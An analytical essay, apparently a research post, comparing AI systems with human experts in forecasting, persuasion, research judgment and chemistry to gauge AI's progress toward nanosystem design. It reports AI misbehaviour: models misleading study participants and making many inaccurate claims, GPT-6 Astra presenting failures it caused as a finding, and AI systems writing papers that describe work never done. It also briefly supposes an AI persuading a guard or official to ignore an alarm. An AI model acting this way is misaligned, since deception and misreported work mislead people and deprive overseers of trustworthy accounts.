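The test asked models to apply known methods, and they remain worse at choosing an important problem or noticing when to change direction. It shows that AI can do an expert's work much faster and more cheaply, but not that it can solve problems that were beyond the experts.

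### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right. Google DeepMind published its hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026, and AFP reported in November that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) estimated that the useful range of weather forecasts had been growing by about one day per decade. The comparison is rough, because their estimate was for weather in general, but it suggests that DeepMind made about a decade's worth of progress in one step.

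In September, the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the first part of the 2026 season. The model's errors in predicting storms' paths five days ahead were up to 30% smaller, but it predicted storms' strength only about as well as the official forecasts did.

The forecasters who lost this comparison were experts with the best tools available. The center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best. This is a small piece of evidence against Grace's argument that people with AI will keep up with AI on its own, though forecasters also have to consider things that an accuracy score doesn't measure, such as keeping their warnings consistent from day to day.

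The gain is still modest compared with the gain in Go. In a chaotic system, extending a forecast by each extra day is harder than raising a rating in a game, so we would expect a modest gain even from a reasoner far better than any human.

### Political and economic events

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections is easier to test than most claims about superintelligence. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models and people about wars, economic statistics and other matters that nobody knows the outcome of yet. It uses the Brier score, the average of

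(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

In October 2025 the institute reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) and 0.101 for the best model, where lower is better. The model had already passed the members of the public who took part. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would catch the superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from late 2025 to early 2028.

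If AI models catch up with trained people, that won't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to end up close to the best people. The models' scores after that point would test their view. If the scores level off near 0.08, trained people were probably close to the limit for the information they had. If the scores keep falling at the same rate, people were missing a great deal.

A score of 0.08 may already contain little avoidable error. Suppose every question has a likelier answer whose true chance is 91%. A forecaster who knew that and always said 91% would score

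0.91 × 0.09² + 0.09 × 0.91² ≈ 0.08

and nobody with the same information could do better. But the same score is also consistent with questions that a much better forecaster could answer almost perfectly. The best evidence about the limit would come from models that have clearly passed the superforecasters, and it would be a mistake to treat the 2025 result as the last word after a year of such fast progress elsewhere.

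### Persuasion

Experiments on persuasion have so far found effects that are large compared with those of political campaigns but fall well short of controlling what people think.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political questions with one of 19 models, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale. A model trained with ten times as much computing was about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, a thousand times as much computing would add about 5 points.

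How developers tuned a model after its main training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive combination the researchers found moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26. It persuaded people by making many factual claims, nearly a third of which were inaccurate.

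Larger models seem to have even less of an advantage when they persuade with a single message. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. There may be a low limit on how persuasive a short message can be, as there is on skill in a simple game, whereas a conversation lets the model answer objections.

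Neither experiment shows whether AI has passed the best human persuaders. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) at least compares AI with people who had money at stake. In the study, 1,242 participants took an online quiz while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them toward certain answers. People followed Claude's advice about 68% of the time and the human's about 60%. When the aim was to mislead, Claude lowered people's accuracy by about 15 points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders did. Participants earned money for correct answers, so when Claude misled them it was persuading them against their own interests, though the sums were very small.

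The human persuaders were ordinary participants, though, and a professional negotiator might have done better. People are also harder to persuade on politics. Before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had a model argue for Kamala Harris with people likely to vote for Donald Trump. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports an average shift of 3.9 points out of 100 toward her. That is several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement, but most of them still preferred Trump.

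All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and the participants in the experiments had little at stake. The results therefore can't show whether a newer model could gain a guard's trust over six months or persuade an official to ignore an alarm. They do suggest that persuasiveness grows slowly with model size, so a sudden jump to controlling people as reliably as machines seems less likely than a sudden jump in mathematical ability.

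### Work that is hard to grade

Many important tasks can't be checked quickly. Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet.

Epoch points out that a person who handed in such work would have had it sent back. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their limit on text so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a badly cluttered chart. Both did better on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis. Epoch had already removed one task, making a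 basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

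A model that can't recognize better work will have trouble improving its own. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows program, tested this kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, argued about their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test used 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The paper estimates that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

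With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs that answered different questions. On pairs that answered the same question, the models may have given too much weight to how well each proposal fitted the question. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

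This weakness compounds over many choices. Suppose an AI has written 1,024 research plans and a judge uses a knockout tournament to find the best one, which must win ten comparisons in a row. If we count agreement with the researchers as being right, a judge who is right 77% of the time picks the best plan with probability 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%. A judge who is right 60% of the time picks it about 0.6% of the time. A perfect checker, like the one mathematicians have in Lean, would always pick it.

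The researchers' choices might be poor. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More seriously, a model with better judgment than the researchers would disagree with them whenever they were wrong, and the test would count each disagreement as an error. *TASTE* therefore has a ceiling, as chess does, and its design sets that ceiling at the human level.

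*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this problem. It gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals and compared them with the papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same topics and methods but rarely the same concrete plans. Their plans don't appear to have been better than the researchers'. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals lower, with the largest gap in expected chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

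The experts still judged only which proposals they expected to succeed. The only way to learn whether a strange proposal was brilliant is to carry it out, and nobody will do that for 90,000 proposals.

Paid freelance work is easier to judge, because a client either accepts it or doesn't. The Remote Labor Index compares AI's work with that of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more projects than their predecessors. But the index measures only whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, so it can't show how far an AI surpasses professionals.

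### Which of these fields nanosystem design resembles

| Field | The best AI compared with people | Has it leveled off? | What it takes to check an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Far above everyone | Chess ratings are limited by draws; Go went on rising well past people | A finished game |
| Mathematics | Solves problems that had defeated people for generations | No sign of it | Computer time, if the proof is in Lean |
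| Hurricane paths | Better than official forecasts | No sign of it | A few days |
| Political and economic events | Slightly behind superforecasters in 2025 | Not by 2025 | Weeks to years |
| Persuasion | Better than ordinary paid persuaders in 2025 | Still rising slowly with size | A trial with many people |
| Research judgment | Behind experienced researchers | Unclear | Carrying out the research |

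Designing a nanosystem resembles mathematics in that success is easy to recognize, since a machine that copies itself would be hard to mistake for one that can't. But each check requires an experiment. If a check took one second, an AI that needed 5,000 attempts could check them all in under an hour and a half. If it took a day, the same attempts would take almost 14 years in one laboratory, or 50 days in a hundred laboratories.

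Diamond chemistry also resembles weather forecasting, because physicists know the equations that govern both and can't solve them exactly. But DeepMind's weather model could learn from decades of measurements and can be tested on new storms every year, while diamond chemistry has almost no such record.

Medicinal chemistry offers some evidence of how well AI can reason about molecules. OpenAI's MedChemBench tests how well models read chemical structures, explain experimental results and predict how compounds will behave in experiments whose results the models haven't seen. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 83.3%, compared with 58.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress has slowed, but this may be because scores are nearing the test's maximum. GPT-6 Astra did best at reconstructing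 structures and explaining evidence. It did worse at choosing compounds and predicting numerical measurements, which a designer of molecular machines would need to do constantly. OpenAI gives no score for human chemists, so the results don't show whether the models outperform them.

The closest match to the whole job is probably a test at Carnegie Mellon University, which the business news site Inc. Russia describes. Ten specialists from US national laboratories chose 15 open problems in fields that included computational chemistry and materials science. Nine AI systems with powerful computers, internet access and no time limit wrote 135 papers. None of the papers met all the specialists' conditions.

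About 114 of the papers failed on scientific honesty, usually because the AI described work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 clean papers, but it was also the judge. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. More time didn't help the weaker systems. One spent 19.5 hours on an average problem and did badly, while Astra's median was 1.3 hours.

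A designer who reports tests that never happened will not make much progress on molecular machinery, because each part depends on the previous one working. This fault may come more from training than from a lack of intelligence, and developers might fix it quickly. The systems were also older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. I still give this result more weight than the Riemann proof in judging how close AI is to designing a nanosystem, because it involved long projects about the physical world in which the AI had to notice its own mistakes.

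The Riemann proof is better evidence of how high ability could eventually go. A century of work in a field is no longer a good reason to assume that the best human scientists are near the limit. Neither result shows how quickly an AI's ability in one field will spread to another.

A person's ability at one task is usually a guide to their ability at others, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, could probably spot a badly designed experiment. The abilities of AIs depend much more on what their developers could train them to do. GPT-6.2 Astra is near the top of Epoch's index but scored below chance on *TASTE*, a combination that would be very odd in a human researcher. Conversely, an AI with poor taste in research proposals might still be excellent at molecular design if it had a fast and accurate simulator to practice on, as AlphaZero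 had the rules of Go.

Such a simulator would move much of nanosystem design from the bottom of the table toward the top. Developers could look for signs of one long before anyone built a factory. Each time CBN Nano Technologies plans to try a new molecular tool, developers could ask models which bond will break, record the predictions before the trial, and compare them with those of the company's chemists.
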